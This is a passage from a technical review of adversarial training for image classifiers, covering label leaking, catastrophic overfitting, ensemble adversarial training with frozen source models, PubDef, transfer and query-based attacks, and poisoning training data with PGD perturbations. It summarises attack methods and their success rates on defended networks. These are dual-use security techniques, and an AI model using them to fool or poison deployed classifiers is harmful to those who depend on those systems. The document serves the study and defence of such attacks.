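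He and colleagues found clear evidence that a network can infer the label from the perturbation. They gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, computed an FGSM perturbation for each random label, and checked whether the network predicted that label. FGSM pushes an image away from the label it is given, so a normal network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time. A network trained on its own FGSM perturbations at $\varepsilon = 16$ predicted it more than 90% of the time, and one trained at $\varepsilon = 8$ did so up to about 40% of the time. Most of this ability could depend on just one of the first layer's 64 output channels. Removing that channel from the $\varepsilon = 8$ network cut its accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed its clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

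He and colleagues call this self-fitting, because the same weights produce the pattern and recognise it. A frozen source model rules out self-fitting in that strict sense, since its gradients cannot change to make the label easier to recognise, but its perturbations still depend on the label.

The linear classifier from the first section shows how bad this could get. Its score was $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ FGSM adds $(-0.3, +0.3, -0.3)$ to every "yes" input and the opposite to every "no" input. Take the "yes" input $(0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ and the "no" input $(0.3, 0.9, 0.4)$, and let $s = x_1 - x_2 + x_3$:

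| Input | $s$ before FGSM | $s$ after FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| "No" | −0.2 | 0.7 |

A new classifier trained only on the perturbed inputs can label both correctly by outputting "yes" whenever $s$ is below 0.25, but this rule misclassifies both clean inputs. Adding the clean inputs to the training data makes the rule useless, because each value of $s$ then occurs once with each label.

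A neural network's gradient signs vary from image to image, so the pattern should be harder to learn than in this example. How much harder is unclear, since the experiments on leaking above used perturbations from the network under training. A network may still learn the pattern. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the failure of single-step training as the same kind of problem as backdoor attacks and unlearnable data. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen answer. Unlearnable data contains patterns that a network learns in place of the real content. Networks can learn both kinds of pattern even when the patterns are fixed before training starts.

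Using the source model's predicted label instead of the correct one is unlikely to help much. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, a clean model classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so the two labels usually match. One could check for label leaking by adapting He and colleagues' test to compute perturbations on the source model for random labels. If the new classifier's predictions follow those labels, it has learned the pattern.

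### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Wong and colleagues named a sudden collapse during single-step training "catastrophic overfitting" and suggested that it explained why earlier attempts with FGSM had failed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines it as a jump in accuracy under the attack used for training and a simultaneous plunge under a stronger attack. Ordinary overfitting appears as a gap between accuracy on training and test images, but these two changes occur on the training images as well, because the network has overfitted to the attack.

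Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion connect this change to the earlier result of Tramèr and colleagues.

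The two failures are probably closely related but don't look identical. Before the CIFAR-10 collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step was a good attack, and the network was becoming robust. Tramèr and colleagues compared only finished networks, so their measurements don't show whether the ImageNet network ever went through such a phase.

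Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that after the collapse a small FGSM step can fool the network where a full one does not, because a new boundary between classes has appeared along the path of the step. A change to a very small part of the network may be enough to cause this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

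Researchers still disagree about what drives the collapse. Under the degenerate-minimum account, training finds masking because masking lowers the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested something close to this by saving the weights every 100 batches, along with their moving average, which stayed robust. Pan then measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, but accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. On this evidence, the weights drift into the collapsed, gradient-masked state because the training loss does not penalize the drift.

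Pan also concludes that the training attack becomes harmless, so the network is effectively training on clean images. He et al. think the perturbations actively help the network, because clean accuracy is low after a collapse at large budgets. Both may be right in different settings. Pan worked at $\varepsilon = 8$, where clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse and the random-label effect was much weaker.

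### Preventing the collapse without a second model

The obvious reply is that a trainer can avoid the collapse and still use current-model perturbations. Wong and colleagues compared several ways of doing so on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, testing each network with 50 steps of white-box PGD from ten random starts:

| Current-model training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
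| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Early stopping is the easiest of these to add. After each epoch, the trainer runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops training if accuracy under this attack suddenly drops. But the network then gets less training, and its clean accuracy is 14 points lower.

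Random starts work much better, but the result depends on how the start is drawn and how large the step is. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network with their random-step attack, and it got only 18.0% right under 20-step PGD. When Wong and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start uniformly from the whole perturbation budget and then taking a full-sized step gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

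Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations after setting every feature's perturbation to the maximum allowed size, which removes the variation in size. The network was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD. They argue that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation smaller, so a single gradient approximates the loss more accurately. With early stopping for both, FGSM with a step of 7 instead of 8 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with random starts.

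This also suggests why random starts fail at larger budgets. In the same study, random starts prevented the collapse up to $\varepsilon = 9$, but at $\varepsilon = 10$ accuracy under PGD was 0%. Training with two-step PGD or the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. So more than one step is not always enough, but the usual seven or ten steps were reliable in these experiments.

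Andriushchenko and Flammarion later added a penalty called GradAlign, which keeps gradients pointing in similar directions across the perturbation budget. It prevented the collapse even at $\varepsilon = 32$, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the perturbation to the budget. This raised accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 47.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and prevented the collapse up to $\varepsilon = 11$. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and *SORA* (2026) describes a family of methods that adjust the step size during training.

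Pan's remedy follows from the drift explanation. When accuracy under PGD drops on a set of validation images, the trainer resets the weights to their moving average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none collapsed with it, and the networks trained with it reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. The reset doesn't need a separately trained model, but it works only with a training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and it failed with plain FGSM.

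These fixes weaken the original case for a separate source model. A random start can prevent masking at ordinary perturbation budgets, and the resulting network also has substantial white-box robustness. A frozen source still has an advantage because its perturbations cannot weaken during training at any budget.

### Single-step fine-tuning of pretrained models

The collapse may also be less of a problem when training starts from pretrained weights. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took image transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets, using plain FGSM on the current model. They saw no catastrophic overfitting at $\varepsilon = 4$ or $8$. For one of the architectures, a Swin transformer, average accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.39 points lower than after PGD fine-tuning at $\varepsilon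 = 4$, and 1.39 points lower at $\varepsilon = 8$. FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter of the time. Random starts and GradAlign brought no further improvement.

The stability of fine-tuning seems to depend on how much of the network is trained. When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned all the weights, overfitting began at $\varepsilon = 12$ and became serious at $\varepsilon = 16$. When they trained only the final layer, fine-tuning remained stable up to $\varepsilon = 32$. They suggest that freezing most of the weights keeps the model away from the degenerate minimum. This fits the finding that altering one filter or channel can be enough to cause a collapse.

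Although training was stable at large budgets, the final-layer model trained with FGSM was only about half as robust at $\varepsilon = 32$ as the one trained with PGD, because a single step is a weaker attack at that budget. The pretrained transformers had also already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, so the experiments do not show whether single-step fine-tuning would be as stable starting from a clean model.

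## Protection against attacks transferred from other models

A frozen source model is most useful against transferred attacks, because the new classifier was trained on perturbations from other models. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ensemble adversarial training, which is still the best-known use of frozen source models.

### Ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet

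They trained three networks, each with two or three frozen clean models as extra sources of perturbations:

| New classifier | Frozen clean sources |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, 50-layer ResNet v2 |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, 50-layer ResNet v2, Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

For each batch of 16 images, the training program picked one source at random, either a frozen model or the network being trained. It then replaced half of the images with versions perturbed by a single step towards the least likely class. With two frozen sources, about half of the training images were clean, a third had fixed perturbations from the frozen models, and a sixth had perturbations from the network being trained. The experiment is good evidence that frozen sources help, but it doesn't test fixed perturbations alone.

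Three other clean models served only as sources of test attacks: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. Tramèr and colleagues ran five attacks on each of these models and on all three combined, which makes 20 transferred attacks. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of them caused on 10,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 16/256$:

| Network and training | Clean error | One step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
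|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| with current-model perturbations | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| with two frozen sources as well | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| with three frozen sources as well | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, clean images only | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| with current-model perturbations | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| with two frozen sources as well | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

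For Inception v3, training with perturbations from frozen models reduced error under the worst transferred attack by about seven percentage points but increased error on clean images by about two. Inception ResNet v2 had a slightly larger reduction under attack and a smaller increase on clean images. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks used smaller batches and took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the network trained on its own perturbations.

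Frozen sources could help both by separating the perturbations from the network under training, which prevents gradient masking, and by making the perturbations more varied. Tramèr and colleagues think separation matters more. Adding a third frozen source to Inception v3's training improved the worst result under transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, while error under the white-box single-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3% because the network trained on fewer of its own perturbations.

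Their MNIST experiments support this reading. A single frozen source with the same architecture as the new classifier adds little variety, but training with one lowered a convolutional network's highest error over 12 transferred attacks from 10.8% to 6.6%. Using three frozen sources lowered it only slightly further, to 6.5%. For another convolutional network, the highest error fell from 8.9% to 6.8% with one source, but only to 8.8% with three. Variety still had some effect on the first network's average error, which was 5.2% with one source and 4.3% with three.

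### A bound on future attacks

The held-out models give some evidence about attacks that the classifier was not trained on. Tramèr and colleagues also offer a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one data distribution and then applied to another. Here the training distributions $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$ each consist of images perturbed on one of $k$ frozen models, and $\mathcal{A}^*$ consists of images from a future attacker.

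Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a family of classifiers, such as all possible weight settings of one network. For a classifier $h$ in this family, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss on $N$ perturbed training images, and $R^*(h)$ is the expected loss on the attacker's images. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every $h$ in the family satisfies

$$|\hat{R}(h) - R^*(h)| \;\le\; \text{disc} + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

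The term $R_N(\mathcal{H})$, called the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random labels on $N$ examples. It shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, and so does the last term. The discrepancy, disc, does not:

$$\text{disc} = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_k}{k}, \qquad d_i = \max_{g,\,h} \, \left| p_i(g,h) - p^*(g,h) \right|$$

Here $p_i(g,h)$ is the probability that two classifiers $g$ and $h$ from the family give the same answer to an image from $\mathcal{A}_i$, and $p^*(g,h)$ is the same probability for the attacker's images. Each $d_i$ comes from the pair of classifiers for which these two rates differ most. Suppose there is one frozen source, and two classifiers in the family agree on 95% of its images but only 60% of the attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.35. If the loss is the error rate, the bound does not rule out an error rate on the attacker's images 35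 points higher than in training.

The proof covers training that uses only frozen sources, so it applies better to the pure method than to the ImageNet networks. It doesn't require the attacker to stay within the perturbation budget. But it assumes that future attacks will resemble the training attacks, and whether they will is what a defender would most like to know.

Tramèr and colleagues did not measure the discrepancy, and for a flexible network it could be close to 1. If the network can learn to tell which attack produced an image, the family of classifiers includes two that agree on all the training images and disagree on all the attacker's images. The bound then permits any error rate. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger guarantees were out of reach for tasks as large as ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

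### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a tougher test, a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Some teams submitted programs that perturb images, others submitted classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every classifier. An attack could not query the classifiers it would face.

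The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, included as a baseline, came first among 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so the attackers had its weights for the final round. That round used 5,000 secret images, 156 attacks and 107 defences, with a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 for each batch of 100 images. The network dropped to 56th place:

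| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoisers in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about protection against transferred attacks, because the winning attack computed its perturbations on eight networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained ones (*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, 2017). This made it close to a white-box attack on the released network. Random changes to the image probably helped because they disrupted perturbations that attackers had fitted to the exact network.

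Most of the top defences built on the released network. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winner averaged the outputs of two ensemble-trained networks and two clean ones, each behind its own denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The team trained its denoisers on images from 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterated attacks on several models at once. This method also uses perturbations from separate models, but the new network learns to remove them instead of classifying the perturbed images.

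Denoisers can protect a classifier without retraining it. *MAPE* (2026) extends this idea by using perturbations from several source models. Its defence protected two classifiers trained independently of it, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and had higher accuracy than the 2017 denoiser under every attack in the comparison.

### Stronger transferred attacks

The protection of the ensemble-trained networks depended heavily on the quality of the attacks available in 2017. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, FGSM transferred best, iterated attacks transferred less well, and combining the three held-out models gave the attacker no advantage. Later attackers found ways to make iterated attacks on combined models transfer much better.

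An ordinary iterated attack fits the source model too closely because it follows every turn of that model's gradient, including turns that other models do not share. The team that won the 2017 competition added momentum, so that each step follows a running sum of the gradients so far, which smooths out the turns. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) also resized and padded the image at random before computing each gradient. Against the top competition defences and the official baselines, this attack had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack.

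Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, looked at which parts of an image the networks relied on. Clean networks relied on similar regions, while defended networks relied on different ones, so a perturbation fitted to a clean network's regions often missed. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would take too much computation, but convolutional networks respond similarly to slightly shifted images, so it is nearly enough to blur a single gradient:

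$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(W * \nabla_x L(\phi, x, y)\right)$$

Here $W$ is a small grid of weights, and $*$ averages each gradient value with its neighbours using these weights. The best attack by Dong and colleagues fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. Three of the eight were the ensemble-trained networks.

A comparison by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, isolates the effect of the attack algorithm. They computed all perturbations on the same four clean models, at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, and applied them to the three ensemble-trained networks. These are the success rates:

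| Attack on four clean models | Inception v3, two frozen sources | Inception v3, three frozen sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 27.1% | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 50.5% | 49.3% | 32.3% |
| With shifted copies | 73.5% | 68.1% | 59.7% |
| With shifted and resized copies | 87.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| With shifted, resized and dimmed copies | 95.6% | 95.1% | 92.4% |
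| The same, with variance reduction | 98.6% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

Xiong and colleagues added variance reduction. The gradients of different source models point in nearly unrelated directions, so their plain average is a poor guide to what will fool a new model. The attack takes a series of small trial steps, each on one randomly chosen model, and corrects each gradient for how far that model differs from the average.

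The four source models included an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, the same designs that supplied fixed perturbations during training. The defended networks had therefore been trained on perturbations from very similar models, but only on single-step perturbations. Training on perturbations from a source model evidently does not protect a classifier from every attack computed on that model.

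In an April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that the best transferred attack at the time cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22%. They added that ensemble adversarial training still made networks more robust to such attacks, but that adversarial training with multi-step attacks had superseded it in white-box and black-box settings. Researchers still use the ensemble-trained networks as targets, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports further improvements in attacking them.

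### A frozen surrogate for vision transformers

Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, took all their training perturbations from a frozen model rather than from the model being trained. They froze a small transformer trained with DINO, a method that doesn't use labels, and trained only a classification layer on top to sort 93,600 ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". This undefended classifier had 97.3% accuracy on clean images.

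For the defended version, they used PGD to generate perturbed images against a frozen surrogate model for the same task. They then trained a new classification layer on batches chosen at random to be either clean or perturbed. They call this ensemble adversarial training, although the perturbations come from only one model and never from the network being trained. It therefore isolates the effect of fixed perturbations much better than the ImageNet experiment does.

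With a training budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy over eight attacks rose from 24.0% to 87.3%, and clean accuracy fell to 93.3%. But seven of the eight attacks came from the undefended classifier, which shares its frozen transformer with the defended one. The eighth came from a larger DINO transformer:

| Source of the PGD test attack, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | Undefended | Trained on fixed perturbations |
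|---|---|---|
| Undefended small transformer | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Larger transformer | 7.7% | 66.0% |

The 66.0% figure is the better estimate of protection against an attacker with a different model, although both transformers were trained with DINO. None of the attacks used the defended classifier, and Rando and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

The defended classifier did better on PGD images from the small transformer than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. A linear layer trained only on PGD images with correct labels classified 99.9% of new PGD images correctly but only 0.6% of clean ones, while guessing among the nine classes would give about 11%. The layer must have relied on a pattern produced by the attack, much as in the linear example of label leaking above. Including clean images in training prevented this collapse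 in clean accuracy, but the defended classifier may still use the pattern when it is present. Part of the 98.7% could then come from recognising the attack, which would not help against an attack that leaves a different pattern.

### PubDef and attacks from public models

The 2017 networks trained only on single-step perturbations, and all their frozen sources were clean models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, used stronger attacks and more varied sources, and designed the defence for a particular attacker. This attacker can

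- download every public model for the task and attack it with full access;
- submit perturbed inputs to the target, but not run an attack that needs many queries;
- not train or fine-tune a model.

With $s$ public models and $a$ attack algorithms, the attacker then has $s \cdot a$ possible attacks to choose from. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this choice as a game between the attacker and the defender. In a simple version, the defender trains one classifier against each attack and picks among the classifiers at random. With four source models and PGD, the defender's average accuracy is 73.0% when both players choose with their best probabilities.

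One classifier trained against all four attacks does better. Its training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{s \cdot a} \pi_i \, L(\theta, x + \delta_i, y)\right]$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation from attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker chooses it. The perturbations do not depend on $\theta$, so this is training on fixed perturbations with several sources and a share of clean data. With equal probabilities, accuracy under the four attacks was between 90.4% and 96.3%.

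There is no known efficient way to solve this larger game exactly, so PubDef uses rules of thumb. Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by how they were trained: normally, adversarially with a cap on the change to each pixel, adversarially with a cap on the overall size of the perturbation, or for robustness to corruptions such as blur. PubDef takes one source model from each group, so only one is normally trained, and replaces a source if attacks from another model in its group do more damage. For CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the researchers left out the third group because public models of that kind were hard to find.

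For testing, they combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, including momentum, shifted copies and random resizing. The attacker knows the defence and picks the most damaging of the 264 combinations:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, current-model perturbations | 85.3% | 68.8% |
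| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, current-model perturbations | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, no defence | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, current-model perturbations | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The rows for current-model perturbations show the best published networks with the same architecture as PubDef. PubDef beat them on both measures and all three datasets after training on PGD from only three or four sources. Compared with those training attacks, the worst of all 264 attacks lowered accuracy by a further 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. PubDef generalised much better than the 2017 networks, probably because its sources were more diverse and its training attack took many steps.

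How much of this comes from the clean source? Sitawarin and colleagues left out one group at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Sources used in training | Accuracy under the worst transferred attack |
|---|---|
| All four groups | 88.6% |
| Without the clean model | 83.4% |
| Without the model trained with a per-pixel cap | 80.6% |
| Without the model trained with a cap on overall size | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption-robust model | 56.9% |

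The clean source model contributed least, and a classifier trained only on perturbations from the corruption-robust source model still had over 80% accuracy against attacks from clean models. PubDef is strong evidence for training on fixed perturbations, but weaker evidence for taking them only from a clean model.

Adding more sources within the groups also helped little. With 8, 12 or all 24 public models, accuracy under attack rose by about one point and clean accuracy fell by about one. On CIFAR-10, training each time on the stored perturbation that most harmed the current network was no better than choosing one at random (87.0% compared with 88.6%). On ImageNet, however, training on all the stored attacks, with more weight on those with higher recent loss, reached 63.0%, compared with 58.6% for random choice.

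Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space the budget allows, so a few examples are enough to cover that part. The evidence is weakest for clean models. Perturbations from different clean models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, compared with 0.23 or 0.24 within each group of adversarially trained models.

PubDef also keeps much of the saving in computation. Sitawarin and colleagues make four perturbed versions of each image on each of four sources, with ten PGD steps, which takes as much computation as 16 epochs of current-model training. Each later epoch takes a fifth as much as a current-model epoch, because training samples one stored version at a time. For 50 epochs, the total is equivalent to 26 current-model epochs. Making one version instead of four would cut the attack computation to a quarter, and it lowered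 accuracy under attack by half a point on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet.

### Attackers who train their own models

White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so the defence is useful only while the weights stay secret. Sitawarin and colleagues accept this and argue that attackers rarely have the weights. They also point out that anyone who receives a device containing the model can try to extract its weights. PubDef is therefore better suited to a classifier on a company's server than to one inside a phone or a car.

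The assumption that the attacker cannot train a model is harder to defend. It could hold where training data is private and expensive to label, but for tasks such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the images and training code are public. An attacker could even use the PubDef procedure to train a copy of the defended model and compute perturbations on it. None of the 264 test attacks is of this kind.

Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar in 2017 and found that perturbations from the Inception v3 trained with three frozen source models did little harm to the one trained with two. But they used the attacks of the time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that defences built in similar ways share weaknesses, so that breaking one exposes the others. Transfer was weak between defences that behaved differently, for example from a weak image purifier (a component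 that cleans inputs before classification) to a stronger one. A defender who uses a published recipe should therefore probably expect attacks to transfer better than they do in tests with unrelated models.

It is also hard to predict which source model will give an attacker the strongest transferred attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and computed nine attacks on representative models from across the ranking. A source's own robustness did not predict how well its perturbations transferred. *Defense That Attacks* found that perturbations from adversarially trained sources transferred clearly better than those from clean ones, so a test with only clean sources could easily miss the strongest attack.

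Current-model PGD training is an alternative to fixed perturbations even for a defender who only worries about transferred attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy under PGD attacks computed on a normally trained copy, and it also had substantial white-box robustness. PubDef's main advantage is higher clean accuracy, at 96.1% on CIFAR-10 compared with 85.3% for the best current-model alternative. This matters most where attacks are rare and mistakes on ordinary inputs have serious consequences.

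### Attackers who can query the model

*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) describes transfer attacks and query-based attacks as the two main kinds of black-box attack. Query-based attacks remove much of the benefit of keeping the model's weights secret, because the attacker can use the deployed model's answers to improve the perturbation.

If the model returns confidences, the attacker can estimate its gradient by changing one feature at a time and recording how the loss changes:

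$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(\theta, x + c\,e_i, y) - L(\theta, x, y)}{c}$$

Here $c$ is a small number, and $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 3,073 queries. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker could combine such an estimate with their random-step attack to fool an ensemble-trained network.

An attacker who can query the target can also improve a transferred attack by training a substitute model on the target's answers. As Kurakin and colleagues explain, the attacker can choose inputs that reveal where the target's class boundaries lie, so the substitute resembles the target more closely and its perturbations transfer better. These perturbations are unlike the ones used to train the target, which came from a normally trained model.

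More efficient attacks need fewer queries. Sitawarin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with the Square attack, a random search that uses the model's confidences. They also tried a separate defence that adds random noise to each input to make the answers less informative:

| Training | Noise | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
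| Current-model perturbations | None | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| No defence | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Current-model perturbations | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef resists the first 100 queries better than an undefended network but has almost no protection left after 1,000. With noise, it is slightly ahead of current-model training. Most of that protection comes from the noise, which by itself raises the undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%. With half as much noise, PubDef's clean accuracy is 92.6%, but current-model training is slightly ahead after 1,000 queries (76.5% to 75.6%). An attacker could probably cancel some of the noise by sending each query several times and averaging the answers, but this would take more queries.

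If a model returns only the predicted class, an attacker can't make the gradient estimate above, but other attacks work with the class alone. Using 1,000 queries, one such attack fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average perturbation of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed 0.047 for PubDef and 0.154 for the network trained on current-model perturbations.

The operator of a classifier can limit the number of queries, watch for long runs of similar inputs, or block an account after a failed attempt. Sitawarin and colleagues are thinking of such systems, for example authentication and malware detection, where a failed attack can expose the attacker immediately. A public image classifier that answers unlimited queries from anonymous users allows an attacker to make as many as the table lists, and PubDef's training adds little protection there without other defences.

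## What the new classifier learns from fixed perturbations

Training on fixed perturbations can protect a classifier against transferred attacks, but it can also ruin its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a dog until the source model classifies it as a cat. The procedure labels this picture "dog" to teach the new classifier to ignore the perturbation. But the perturbation may contain patterns, too faint for people to notice, that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. The new classifier can then fit its training data by learning to associate these cat patterns with the label "dog".

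### Training on perturbed images alone

The clearest evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), which used fixed perturbations for data poisoning, or deliberately changing training data so that models trained on it fail. The paper's example is a social media company that publishes its users' photos but doesn't want others to train models on them.

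Their method is the procedure described above with no clean images mixed in. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on clean CIFAR-10 images and froze it. They then ran 250 steps of PGD against it on every training image, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, kept the correct labels, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result. It classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly but almost no clean ones:

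| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| With random noise, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 90.52% |
| With fixed perturbations, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 40.14% |
| With fixed perturbations, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 6.25% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The network did just as badly on the clean versions of its own training images (6.16%), so the usual gap between training and test images doesn't explain the low accuracy. The small mismatch between altered and unaltered images doesn't explain it either, because random noise with the same size limit did little harm. Four other architectures trained on the same perturbed images scored between 6% and 11%.

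Accuracy fell from 16.53% with 50 PGD steps to 9.87% with 100, whereas a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM images still reached 76.35%. PGD is much more harmful than FGSM when the training set contains no clean images, although it seemed the safer choice for avoiding label leaking.

All these figures measure accuracy on unaltered images, not robustness. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that Fowl and colleagues never attacked their new classifiers. It reports that a ResNet-18 trained normally on such data had 0% accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD.

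On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same perturbations did less damage. Fowl and colleagues suspected that the attack was pushing most images into a small number of classes, so that the added patterns gave little information about the correct label and the new network ignored them. They therefore fixed a target for each class, always the one three places further down the list. A ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet images scored 66.56%, and the perturbations lowered this as follows:

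| Perturbations | $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct class | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Towards a fixed target for each class | 3.57% | 1.45% |

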